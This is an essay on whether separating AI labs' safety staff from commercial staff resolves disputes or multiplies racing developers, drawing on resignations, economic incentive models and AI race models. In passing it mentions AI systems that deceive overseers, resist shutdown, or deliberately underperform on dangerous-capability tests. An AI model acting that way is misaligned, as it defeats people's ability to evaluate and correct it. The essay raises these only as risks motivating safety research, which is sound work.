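# Splitting safety teams from AI labs: does it settle conflict or fragment the field?

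## What splitting a lab's safety and commercial staff can mean

Splitting a safety team from an AI lab means dividing people who worked under one leadership between two. The labs in question are the frontier labs, the few companies that train the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each employs safety staff, who mainly find, measure or reduce the risks of the company's systems, and commercial staff, who mainly build and sell products. Many researchers do some of both, so the distinction is rough.

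Safety and commercial staff tend to come into conflict when a lab is about to release a model. Suppose the people testing a finished model have seen behaviour they cannot explain and want two more months, while the people selling it have customers waiting and a rival about to launch. If everyone works for one company, the chief executive decides, and the losing side carries on, complains or resigns. If the two groups work for separate organisations, the dispute becomes a negotiation between client and contractor, or a competition between two labs, depending on how they separated. People who care about AI risk disagree about whether either is an improvement.

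### Forms of separation

"Split" can refer to very different arrangements. One way to rank them is by how far they separate the safety work from a business that sells models.

The weakest form of split is a separate team inside the lab, because management can change it on its own authority. OpenAI's Preparedness team, for example, assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July 2026. OpenAI denies this, as Constantin (2026) recounts in *OpenAI preparedness team*, but both sides agree that senior staff within existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biological and cyber risk. OpenAI had already closed three other safety-related teams between May 2024 and February 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026).

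A company can also move the team to another division. Google did this when it took some 90 people who assessed AI risks out of DeepMind, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which cites Wall Street Journal reporting. After such a move, the staff answer to someone other than the builders of the models, but the owner stays the same. Distance from the builders may also reduce the staff's influence, which worried some of the 90.

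A semi-independent subsidiary goes further, with its own leadership and some freedom to set its priorities. DeepMind worked on roughly these terms after Google bought it in 2014, and later tried and failed to gain more independence.

The remaining forms put the safety staff outside the company. In a walkout, staff resign and found a new organisation without the old one's agreement. Some walkouts produce a rival lab, and Anthropic is the standard example. According to *שני אחים, עיתונאי ויזם* in the Israeli business daily Globes, seven people left OpenAI in late 2020 over its approach to safety and set up Anthropic early the next year. A rival lab separates the safety staff from their old employer's commercial side, but it eventually needs a commercial side of its own unless it can do without revenue.

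Other departing staff start research or evaluation organizations that build no frontier models. Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, left in October 2024 and later founded AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent audits of AI models. This route keeps commercial interests out more thoroughly, but it attracts much less funding. AVERI had raised $7.5 million by its launch, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Safe Superintelligence, a lab founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, has reportedly raised $8 billion, about a thousand times as much (Singh, 2026, *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*). This gap gives researchers who want to leave and still work with large models a financial reason to choose a new lab over a nonprofit.

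The strongest form of split is a spin-off, in which the original organisation (the parent) agrees to the separation and usually keeps a stake, a contract or board seats. A walkout removes people, but the parent keeps its models and the team's budget, and can hire replacements. If a lab spun off its whole safety team, the safety function itself would leave.

That last form remains mostly a proposal. There appears to be no case of a frontier lab deliberately spinning off its whole safety team. The nearest agreed spin-offs come from parents of a quite different kind:

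- The Safe AI Forum, which runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety, became an independent nonprofit in 2025. It had begun as a project under the legal and financial wing of FAR.AI, itself a nonprofit, according to the announcement *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025).
- The board of the European think tank CFG decided to turn its advanced-AI programme into a separate foundation, Arq, with its own finances and operations.
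- The Centre for the Governance of AI left the University of Oxford to become a nonprofit. GovAI, as the centre calls itself, gives a mundane reason: its director had the chance of a senior post at DeepMind, and the university would not let him hold both jobs.

None of these parent organizations sold AI models, so none of them risked giving an outsider the power to delay a product. Unlike a think tank's policy staff, a lab's safety team also needs access to unreleased models, training data and the engineers who made them. The success of any spin-off from a lab would therefore depend on the contract that secured this access.

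Two arrangements come closer to a split by moving some of the checking outside the labs, though the labs keep their own safety teams. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to assess its models and safeguards from within the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists source code, model checkpoints and training data among the things the assessors may see. Many safety researchers say this falls well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a joint standards body for AI safety, without government oversight, according to The Information's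 *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

### What the staff disagree about

The oldest complaint is about pace. Altman and Sutskever clashed over how quickly to develop products and how to limit their harms before the board briefly removed Altman in 2023, The Irish Times (2024) reported. Steven Adler, a safety researcher who announced in January 2025 that he had left OpenAI, attributed the problem partly to competition. He wrote in a post that Fortune (2025) quoted that even a lab that wanted to develop artificial general intelligence responsibly would face rivals who "can still cut corners to catch up, maybe disastrously". (OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as autonomous systems able to do most economically valuable work.) If Adler is right, a new organisation that intends to build frontier models will face the same pressure from the start.

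Computing power is a more concrete grievance, because a chip running a safety experiment cannot train the next model or serve a customer at the same time. When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in 2023, it pledged 20% of its computing power to the work. OpenAI disbanded the team after its leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. Leike wrote on leaving that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", a remark The Next Web quotes alongside the pledge.

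Other disputes concern customers and revenue, including some that two more months of testing would not have resolved. NDTV Profit reports that Alex Turner resigned from Google DeepMind after objecting that Google had licensed its technology to the Pentagon without binding restrictions against autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Google replied that keeping users safe remains its top priority. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI in February 2026 with "deep reservations" about its advertising strategy and about ChatGPT's potential for manipulating users.

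A more basic question is who decides about models and launches. In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under a vice-president who also runs research. The chief research officer, Mark Chen, argued that safety staff would gain "an earlier and more direct role" in these decisions. Critics answered that a team reporting inside research has less leverage to delay or block a product. Both claims could well be true, since early involvement and an independent veto are different kinds of power. OpenAI had gone the other way at board level in 2024, when it turned its safety committee into an "independent" oversight body without Altman (Davies, 2024, *OpenAI's safety group to become 'independent' oversight board without Sam Altman*).

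People who work on AI safety disagree with one another as well as with commercial staff. NDTV Profit calls the field "less a united movement than a coalition of camps". Some researchers ask the fairly narrow question of whether models do what they are supposed to do. Others worry about existential risk, such as from a system that deceives its overseers or resists shutdown. A third group focuses on harms already under way, such as entrenched bias, the exploitation of workers who train the models and the concentration of power in a few corporations. This group regards talk of extinction as a distraction. An organisation made up of safety staff would have to choose among these priorities or keep arguing about them.

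Safety researchers also disagree with each other about methods. Rishub Jain, then on DeepMind's safety team, helped show in a 2024 paper that humans and AI together spotted model vulnerabilities better than AI alone, but only by a modest margin. Jain thought the idea deserved much more work. His colleagues, none of whom were on the commercial side, disagreed, so he left the team. He has since left DeepMind and co-founded a nonprofit, Sampura Research, to pursue the idea.

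People's careers also make it hard to separate safety staff from commercial staff. According to Globes, the founders of Anthropic, who left OpenAI over safety, included Tom Brown, who had led the training of OpenAI's GPT-3, and Dario Amodei, who had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback. That technique trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, which makes the model both better behaved and easier to sell.

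Not everyone at the leading AI labs defends the race between them. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote in September 2026 that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who has taken in the stakes. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic that month, said that its staff understand the risks well but are "locked in a race to get there first" (Fortune, 2026). By his account, even a company full of safety-minded people can behave much like its competitors.

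### Exit and voice

The usual terms for these choices come from the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. Hirschman argued that when an organisation declines, its customers or members can leave (exit) or stay and object (voice). Exit hurts the organisation without showing what is wrong. Voice provides more information, but it takes effort, and people make that effort only if they think it might help. Loyalty delays exit, which gives voice some time to work.

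A credible threat to leave gives a complaint its force, so some possibility of exit helps. But if exit is easy, an organisation can lose the people most likely to repair it, because those who care most about quality are often the first to go once a decent alternative exists, and they would also have complained hardest. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railway, which went on performing badly although lorries competed with it. The most dissatisfied shippers switched to road, so the railway lost its best critics, and their departure did it little harm because it could count on public money.

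Leading AI researchers can easily leave their labs. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes a small group who can command extraordinary pay and choose among labs with different cultures and missions. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin argues that staff should use that position as leverage by objecting loudly and sometimes quitting in public, because companies fear that their people will come to see them as "the bad guys" and become harder to keep and hire. But only staff who might still leave have this leverage, and once the critics have gone, managers are left with the colleagues who minded less.

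The political scientist Leonard Schoppa draws a related lesson from Hirschman in *Taking Voice Seriously*, arguing that limits on exit help to produce collective action. He disagrees with theorists who hold that power comes only from being able to leave easily. The union drive by DeepMind employees in London looks like this kind of collective voice, though many of them could presumably find work elsewhere.

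Unlike a shipper who switches from rail to lorries, a researcher who leaves an AI lab because its models might endanger everyone remains exposed to those models. Hirschman recognised that nobody can fully exit an organisation whose output affects the public at large, so the real choice is between voice from inside and voice from outside. Coxon's resignation was an attempt at voice from outside. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to AI risk surged after he announced it, but that lab chiefs' calls for a slowdown contributed too, so his own effect is hard to isolate. Other researchers have said much less on leaving. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril" but gave no specific reason for going, so colleagues who wanted to fix whatever had driven him out would have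 had little information to act on.

### Stability and fragmentation

A split is stable if both organisations keep their stated purpose afterwards and the same disagreement does not split either of them again. The first condition can be tested by comparing what each organisation promised about releases, contracts and money with what it later did. The second can be tested by looking at the reasons people give for leaving later. A quarrel over pay would not count against stability, but a string of resignations over the pace of release would be a bad sign at a lab whose founders had left their previous employer for the same reason, even if nobody had yet founded a third organisation.

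Fragmentation means repeated splitting that leaves more competing developers, or leaves safety staff too scattered to influence any of them. The number of developers is easier to measure, but the obvious count is misleading. The press uses "neolab" for a research-first AI company founded recently by people who left large labs. Singh, drawing on The Economist, reports that founders set up 29 neolabs in two years and raised a combined $23 billion. Fewer than 35% had released a commercial product, and their objectives differ widely. The figure shows how easy it has become for well-known researchers to leave, but it is much weaker evidence that safety disputes multiply rivals. Testing that claim requires counting only labs that grew out of such a dispute and then compete at the frontier.

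A split can be stable and still fragment the field. When two labs separate permanently and each keeps to its purpose, the field has two developers where it used to have one.

Some people want safety-minded staff to have their own organisations, free of commercial managers. Others think that each departure adds a competitor and removes critics from the old lab. A third group would keep the people who build models together and separate only the people who check them, handing that work to third-party evaluators such as METR, which test a lab's models or safety practices. The groups disagree about whether leaving ends the conflict, whether the new organisation keeps its purpose, whether a parent organisation will ever let a valuable unit go, and whether organisations that have split once settle down or keep splitting.

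## The case for separate organisations

### What the founders said

Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI and now runs Anthropic, has given the best-known defence of leaving. In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*), he said it is "incredibly unproductive to try and argue with someone else's vision". He thought people with their own idea of how to develop AI should take some colleagues they trust and carry it out elsewhere. If the new company does well, he argued, others will copy it, and this will change the old employer's behaviour far more than arguing with the boss would.

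He said much the same to Bloomberg two years later, when he described the way to resolve such a dispute as "you go off and do your thing, they go off and do their thing" (Business Today, 2026). He was talking about people who neither share a vision nor trust each other, so the argument doesn't cover every dispute. Colleagues who disagree about a launch but trust each other to weigh the evidence honestly could still settle the matter by talking.

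Amodei also denies that he left because he disliked commercial work. He helped to commercialise GPT-3, and he told Fridman it was false that the founders had left over OpenAI's deal with Microsoft, although they had discussed its terms at length. He says the disagreement was about how to bring powerful AI into the world cautiously and honestly, and whether talk of safety was more than a way to attract recruits. Fortune (2023) reports that he wanted to build a more trusted model. This is one side's account, but it explains why Anthropic was never a safety team on its own. The founders wanted to do the research, the safety work and the selling under one set of principles.

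Safe Superintelligence Inc. plans only one product, a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people. When Ilya Sutskever and his two cofounders launched the company in June 2024, they promised a business model "insulated from short-term commercial pressures" and no distraction from "product cycles", as Hetzner (2024) reported. The company also says on its website that it will advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead. It therefore keeps safety researchers and model builders together, but without colleagues who need something to sell in the meantime. Its testers could take two more months without keeping a customer waiting. Hetzner noted, however, that the founders had not explained how they would cover the company's costs or earn their investors a return.

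### Why work that is hard to measure may need its own job

Economics offers a more general reason to separate the two kinds of work. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied jobs that combine several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. One of their examples is a plan to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests did not measure.

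In the model, an employee divides her effort between two tasks, and the employer sees only an imperfect measure of the results. Her pay is a fixed wage plus a bonus for each unit of measured performance. An hour of either task tires her equally, so she spends each hour wherever it earns the most. She will do some of both only if the two bonus rates are equal. When the employer cannot measure the second task at all, its bonus rate is zero, so the rate for the first must be zero as well. An employer who needs both tasks done should therefore pay a flat salary, even if the first task is easy to measure and a bonus would make her do more of it.

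Suppose an engineer at an AI lab works ten hours a day for a flat salary. The lab wants her to spend six hours building features and four looking for dangerous behaviour in the model, and she has no reason to object. Then the lab adds a bonus of $50 for every hour's worth of features she ships. The four hours of testing now cost her $200 a day in lost bonuses, so if she cares only about money, she will stop testing.

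The lab could try paying for safety testing, but it would need to be able to tell good testing from bad. A report of no problems might mean that the model is safe or that the tester barely looked. If the lab paid for each problem found, the tester would have a reason to report trivial ones.

With two engineers, the lab can instead have one build features for ten hours with the bonus and the other test for ten hours on a flat salary. The tester cannot earn more by neglecting her tests, and the lab can encourage the builder to work harder without losing any testing. If both engineers did both jobs and could earn the bonus, they would spend all twenty hours on features and none on testing. On flat salaries, they would spend twelve hours on features and eight on testing, but the lab could not reward extra effort.

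Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a general version of this. In their model, an employer with two workers should make only one of them responsible for each task, giving one the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other the tasks that are hardest to measure. This holds even if the workers are equally able. The worker with the more measurable tasks should get the stronger bonus and work harder.

The result depends on the employer being able to divide the tasks freely, and Holmstrom and Milgrom warn that quality and output "cannot always be separated". A factory worker on piece rates can always work faster by taking less care. AI labs have the same difficulty with techniques such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which serve both safety and sales. A lab can fairly easily have someone else test a finished model, but the people who train it still make safety decisions and may still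 earn a bonus for speed.

Another assumption of the model is that people will do some work without a bonus. That seems reasonable for researchers who took the job because they worry about AI. A flat salary would be less effective at motivating a tester who didn't care.

### From two jobs to two companies

The argument so far covers two jobs in one company, and the main objection to separate organisations is that they need their own funding. The tester in the example has a salary because the builder's features bring in money. If she leaves to found her own organisation, she has to find money and computing power for her tests. She could sell testing to her old employer, but it could then choose a less demanding tester. She could also build and sell her own models, but then her company has to do both the measurable and the unmeasurable work. The problem of the ten hours would return for the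 whole company, because its investors can see revenue much more easily than risks avoided.

Another of Holmstrom and Milgrom's results strengthens this objection. They compared employees, who look after the firm's assets, with independent contractors, who own theirs. When both the measurable work and the care of the asset matter, their model gives employees a flat wage and contractors strong rewards for output. In fast-food chains, one of their examples, franchisees paid royalties of at most 10% of sales and kept the rest, whereas managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentives tied to sales or profit. They also cited research on electronics firms, which tended to keep sales work in-house where each person's sales were hard to measure.

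A safety team that becomes an independent lab moves the other way, from the salaried manager's position to something like the franchisee's. Ownership has an advantage, since a lab that owned a valuable reputation for safety would have a reason to protect it. But customers would have to be able to tell a safe lab from a careless one, and much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who were neither customers nor shareholders. I therefore think the multitask model is a good argument for separate jobs but a rather poor one for separate companies.

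Anthropic's early finances show how much a separate organisation can cost. By September 2023, about two and a half years after its founding, it had raised billions from Google, Salesforce and Amazon, according to Fortune. The founders no longer answered to their old managers, but they now had investors who expected something in return, including Google, a direct competitor.

Defenders of separate labs reply that a lab with frontier models can fund safety research that would be impossible without such models. When it announced its first safety policy, Anthropic wrote that it had consistently found working with frontier models "an essential ingredient" in developing new ways to reduce AI risk. One reason Amodei gave Fridman is that more capable models may deliberately do badly in tests of their dangerous abilities, so researchers will need to look inside a model to check what it can do. Studying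 that behaviour requires a model capable of it, which a nonprofit with a few million dollars cannot train.

The reply makes a good point about access. Researchers probably do need to work on the most capable models, and owning the lab guarantees that they can, while a contract with another lab might lapse or exclude whatever they most want to see. It is less clear that they need to own a lab, since a strong enough contract would give them the same models without adding a competitor. Anthropic also has an obvious interest in believing that safety research requires a company like itself.

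### Sorting staff by mission

A different economic argument concerns people who care about what their organisation does. In a lecture, Ghatak (2026) listed the conditions under which the usual arguments for incentives and monitoring fail: output is hard to measure, jobs involve several tasks, people have goals other than money, and they may disagree about the mission. All four conditions apply to a frontier lab.

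In the mid-2000s Ghatak and his fellow economist Timothy Besley modelled how people and organisations with different missions find each other, with schools, charities and public agencies in mind. In the model, an employee's effort raises the chance that a project succeeds, and she works harder if success brings her a larger bonus or more personal satisfaction. She gets more satisfaction when she shares her employer's mission. The best bonus for the employer to offer is half the difference between what success is worth to the employer and what it is worth to her, so it shrinks the more she cares. If she cares more than the employer does, the best bonus is zero.

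Suppose success is worth 80 points to the employer, and the employee works hard enough that the percentage chance of success equals her bonus for success plus the satisfaction she gets from it. An employee who dislikes the mission might get 20 points of satisfaction. The employer offers her a bonus of 30, and the chance of success is 50%. An employee who shares the mission might get 60 points of satisfaction. The employer offers her a bonus of only 10, but the chance of success is 70%. Leaving base pay aside, the employer's expected gain rises from 25 points to 49. The employee is also better off, despite the smaller bonus and harder work, because she values the result.

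The case for splitting is that people work harder under a policy they believe in. Besley and Ghatak considered schools that must all teach in the same way, halfway between what two groups of teachers want, which leaves neither group very motivated. If schools can choose their own approach and teachers can choose their school, both groups work harder. A lab that compromises on one extra month of testing may have the same trouble, with testers who think a month is recklessly short and salespeople who think it is wasted. Separate organisations would let each group follow the policy it prefers.

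Amodei runs Anthropic on similar assumptions. He told Fridman that he would rather have a hundred talented people who share the mission than a thousand of whom only two hundred do, because people who don't trust each other need more rules and someone to settle their political battles. He said that Anthropic had grown from about 300 people to 800 in seven or eight months of 2024, and had then slowed its hiring partly to protect this sense of purpose. According to Fortune (2026), he claimed in February 2026 that the company had done "an extraordinarily good job" of holding together, and contrasted it with unnamed AI companies whose employees work against one another. He is not a neutral judge of his own company's morale, but he evidently accepts some loss of growth in order to hire people who share its mission.

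The model is hard to apply to AI labs for two reasons. First, the smaller bonus in the example assumes that the employee does not have a much better offer elsewhere, and leading AI researchers have plenty of offers. When other employers raise their pay, an organisation with a popular mission may have to follow. Second, outside money can undo the matching. A funder who wants a different mission can make a grant conditional on changing it, and the staff then lose some of their motivation. The model best fits organisations with large endowments, but a new lab usually has investors instead.

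The other difficulty seems to me much more serious. In the model, sorting makes both organisations more productive. That is good for two schools, but if they are two AI labs, the less cautious one also gets a more united staff, fewer internal arguments and faster progress, which is what the people who left were worried about. Besley and Ghatak acknowledged that some missions may not serve the public good, and that sorting people by mission could make it harder for a society to solve problems that require everyone to cooperate. Slowing down a dangerous race would be such a problem.

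### The race to the top

Separation would therefore look much better if the cautious lab could change the other lab's behaviour. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top". A lab adopts a safety practice, and customers, the public and potential recruits notice and approve. Rivals who don't want to lose business or staff then adopt it too. Amodei told Fridman that it doesn't matter who wins such a race, or even who started it, as long as everyone copies everyone else's good practices.

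His main example is the Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules that Anthropic published for its own models. The first version, which took effect on 19 September 2023, covered only catastrophic risks (Anthropic, 2023). Anthropic defined these as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without the model.

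The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels by what they can do. In 2024, Amodei placed a chess computer at level 1 and the models of that time at level 2. A model reaches level 3 when it could significantly help people outside governments to cause serious harm, for example with biological weapons. Each level requires stronger protections than the one before, and the company must have them in place if tests show that a model has reached that level. Amodei preferred this to strict rules for every model because he feared that "crying wolf" over harmless systems would discredit later warnings.

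In Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement in which it urged all frontier developers to adopt such policies, the company singled out its commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its models outran its ability to follow the safety procedures. (It has rewritten the policy several times since, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes an appendix on commitments related to competitors.)

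The order of events fits the theory. At the UK's AI safety summit in 2023, Amodei said that Anthropic was the first major AI company to publish a policy of this kind. He told Fridman that OpenAI and Google had adopted similar mechanisms within months, while other companies still had none. He gave no exact dates and did not compare what the policies required. Two companies can both have levels, tests and thresholds while only one has promised to pause. If rivals copied the format but left out that promise, the race to the top would have produced more documents but not necessarily more caution.

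Even close similarity would not prove that Anthropic had influenced the others, because they may all have been responding to the same ideas and pressures. Anthropic credits ARC Evals, an outside group that has since become METR, with originating the framework that inspired its own policy, and OpenAI and Google could have taken the idea from the same place. The British government was also advocating responsible capability scaling around the time of the summit, so companies had a political reason to publish something whether or not Anthropic had gone first.

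Better evidence of influence would be documents or testimony from inside OpenAI or Google showing that managers acted because of Anthropic's policy, or had no such plans until it appeared. Amodei offers something close to this, saying that when Anthropic published its policy, people at other companies used it to push harder for something similar. This is quite plausible, since it is easier to ask an employer for a policy that a competitor already has. But he names nobody, and he has an interest in people believing this.

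Rivals did not follow Anthropic on everything. California's SB 1047 was a bill to regulate AI safety, and Amodei considered some of its key ideas similar to Anthropic's policy. Anthropic suggested changes and felt fairly positive about the final version. By Amodei's account, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft were mostly firmly opposed. The governor vetoed the bill. This is only one case, and the companies may have objected to details of the bill. But it suggests that a lab willing to copy a policy it can later rewrite may still resist similar rules if they become law and it can no longer change them.

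Amodei, the leading advocate of the race to the top, doesn't believe that imitation is enough. He told Fridman that with some dangers it makes no difference if three companies out of five are safe and the other two are not, and that nobody can trust companies to keep voluntary commitments without outside supervision. He wanted regulation for that reason. So he expects the race to leave some labs behind, and a single careless lab could cause a disaster.

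The argument also requires the cautious lab to succeed commercially. Amodei said that rivals will copy a company that manages "to maintain its position in the ecosystem". That gives Anthropic a reason to keep selling competitive models, which brings back the commercial pressure and may make its rivals hurry. Safe Superintelligence chose to have no product on sale, so it has fewer reasons to rush, but OpenAI's customers can't switch to it and OpenAI's managers have little to imitate. It might still influence OpenAI by publishing research or hiring away its staff. A new lab will probably struggle to insulate itself from the market while also having much influence over it.

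Copying also depends on the people who stay behind. If Amodei is right that Anthropic's policy spread because employees elsewhere pressed for one like it, the race to the top needs safety-minded staff inside OpenAI and Google who notice what competitors do and whose managers listen to them. Each walkout removes some of these people, as Hirschman would have predicted, and makes it easier for the old lab to ignore a competitor's good example.

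## The case that splitting fragments the field

### One more competitor

One argument against separate labs is that a new frontier lab comes under commercial pressure once it has to pay for its own models. It loses customers whenever it delays a release for more testing, and the founders' former employer has another rival to consider when its own testers ask for two more months. Even if the founders remain as cautious as when they resigned, their new lab adds to the pressure on everyone, including themselves, to release models sooner.

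Wioletta Dziuda, who models competition between AI firms at the University of Chicago, says that "the more firms you have, the riskier the race becomes" (UChicago News, *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*). In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) concluded that the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams was to "encourage groups to merge", and that dividing teams would rarely help. Neither source is about safety staff in particular, but safety staff who leave a lab to start their own add another team.

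Critics can cite Jacob Coxon's complaint that Anthropic's staff are locked in a race. Jon Benton, who had left Anthropic shortly before Coxon, complained that AI companies were "underinvesting in safety", as Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports. The two resignations suggest that Anthropic's founders ended up taking part in the race, but cannot show that the company sped it up.

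Senior staff who leave a leading lab can be building the most capable models within a few years. A defender of walkouts could reply that the race was crowded anyway, since *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) reports that a 2020 survey found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries. But most of those programmes were far from building the most capable models.

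The same paper mentions the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer decides the outcome for everyone. If each developer independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe and releasing it, the chance that at least one does so is 27% with three developers and 34% with four. If the fourth is a careful newcomer with only a 2% chance of making this mistake, the overall chance is 29%. The newcomer's caution keeps the increase small, but the newcomer can reduce the overall chance below 27% only by making the other three more careful.

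### The race model

Armstrong and colleagues turned the argument into a simple model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random from a range that starts at zero, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

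A team gets 1 point if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. At enmity 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at enmity 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, which is 0.9 for the leader and 0.6 for the runner-up, and enmity is 1. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, its score is 0.4. The runner-up can beat that by cutting its safety to just under 0.2, which gives it almost a 20% chance of success. It does so because it would get nothing if the leader won. The leader therefore has to lower its safety to 0.3, where the runner-up gains nothing by undercutting it. The leader still wins, but with a 70% chance of disaster.

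In general, the leader's safety level is the capability gap between the top two teams divided by enmity, capped at 1. With enmity at 0.5, the same gap of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.6, because the runner-up has less to lose if the leader succeeds.

Extra teams make the race more dangerous by narrowing the gap at the top. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best and second-best of n teams is 1/(n + 1). With enmity at 1, the expected risk of disaster is therefore n/(n + 1). The formula in the paper also gives the risk for lower enmity:

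| Teams | Risk at enmity 1 | Risk at enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.61 |

Each new team adds less risk than the one before. The risk also depends on how bitter the split is. If a third team forms and enmity stays at 0.5, the risk rises from 0.42 to 0.53. If the split is bitter enough to raise enmity to 1 among all the teams, the risk rises to 0.75. A friendly split that eased an existing feud could lower the risk, from 0.67 with two hostile teams to 0.53 with three less hostile ones.

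Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams make the race safer in one case, when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than skimping on precautions. Only weak teams then take risks, and the more teams there are, the less likely a weak one is to win. With enmity at 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 5, their formula gives a risk of 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five. A walkout is a poor way to reach this situation, because the people who leave know what their old colleagues can do. Armstrong and colleagues likewise say that anyone dividing a team would have to ensure that the halves did not remember each other's capabilities.

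### What the model leaves out

The model adds a new team without weakening any other, but a real walkout takes talent from the parent lab, so its effect depends on which lab loses people. The two teams above start at 0.9 and 0.6. If the leader splits into teams of 0.5 and 0.4, the old runner-up leads by only 0.1, and the risk rises from 0.7 to 0.9. If the runner-up instead splits into two teams of 0.3, the leader is 0.6 ahead and the risk falls to 0.4. A walkout from the leading lab therefore looks much worse than one from a lab further back.

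In the model, every team also has the same values, but a lab founded by safety staff may care more about avoiding disaster. Suppose such a lab refuses to go below a safety level of 0.5, and that the leader has a capability of 0.9 and the runner-up 0.6. If the lab is the leader, the runner-up can win with a safety level just below 0.2, so the lab's refusal raises the risk to slightly over 0.8. If the lab is the runner-up, the leader knows it won't go below 0.5. The leader can then raise its own safety to almost 0.8 and still win, which leaves a risk of little more than 0.2.

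In this model, a cautious lab does the most good in second place, as long as the leader trusts it to be cautious and the third-place team is far behind. If a less scrupulous team had a capability of 0.5, the leader would have to worry about that team instead and cut its safety to 0.4.

A new lab usually starts behind, and it is unclear how that affects its behaviour. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, modelled rival states and found that when they are only moderately hostile, the one behind does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) suggests the opposite. Neither setting is much like a market in which a new lab has to keep raising money.

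### Later models

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Its findings address part of the objection about talent, because even if a split only divides the industry's existing resources, the firms in the model together put more of the total into speed. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects building artificial general intelligence to leave it worse off. Dziuda explained to UChicago News that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

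The model also gives some support to the founders of cautious labs. If one firm can convince others that it has committed itself to moving slowly and spending more on safety, the others should slow down too. A new lab could be that firm, though it would need a commitment its investors could not easily undo.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less hopeful about what one lab can achieve by slowing down. In his model, a catastrophe destroys every lab's future earnings, but each lab considers only its own. Each of three labs therefore counts a third of the danger its speed adds, and a fourth lab lowers that share to a quarter, which gives each less reason to slow down. Each lab also wants to reach the market first. When one slows down, its rivals slow down less than it does, and the risk falls by much less than if a common rule bound them all.

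Gan illustrates this with three labs going from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, the transition takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule, it would take 69 months, with a risk of about 4%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% as inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the figures are illustrations of the model rather than forecasts. His result about extra labs also depends on how much danger each one brings. If every new lab adds its own fixed hazard, each lab may race less hard as the number of labs grows, but total risk still rises in the cases he calculated.

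Another of Gan's results complicates the case against splitting. If every lab published its capability research immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the same pace as under a common rule. On this view, the number of labs matters less than whether they can profit from a lead. Gan notes that real open-source releases fall well short of this, because they come late and labs keep some research to themselves.

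#### Should rivals know how far ahead each other are?

Race models differ most on the effect of information. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that teams would be better off not knowing any team's capabilities. In their model, with two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 1, the risk is 0.5 if no team knows any capabilities and 0.67 if every team knows all of them.

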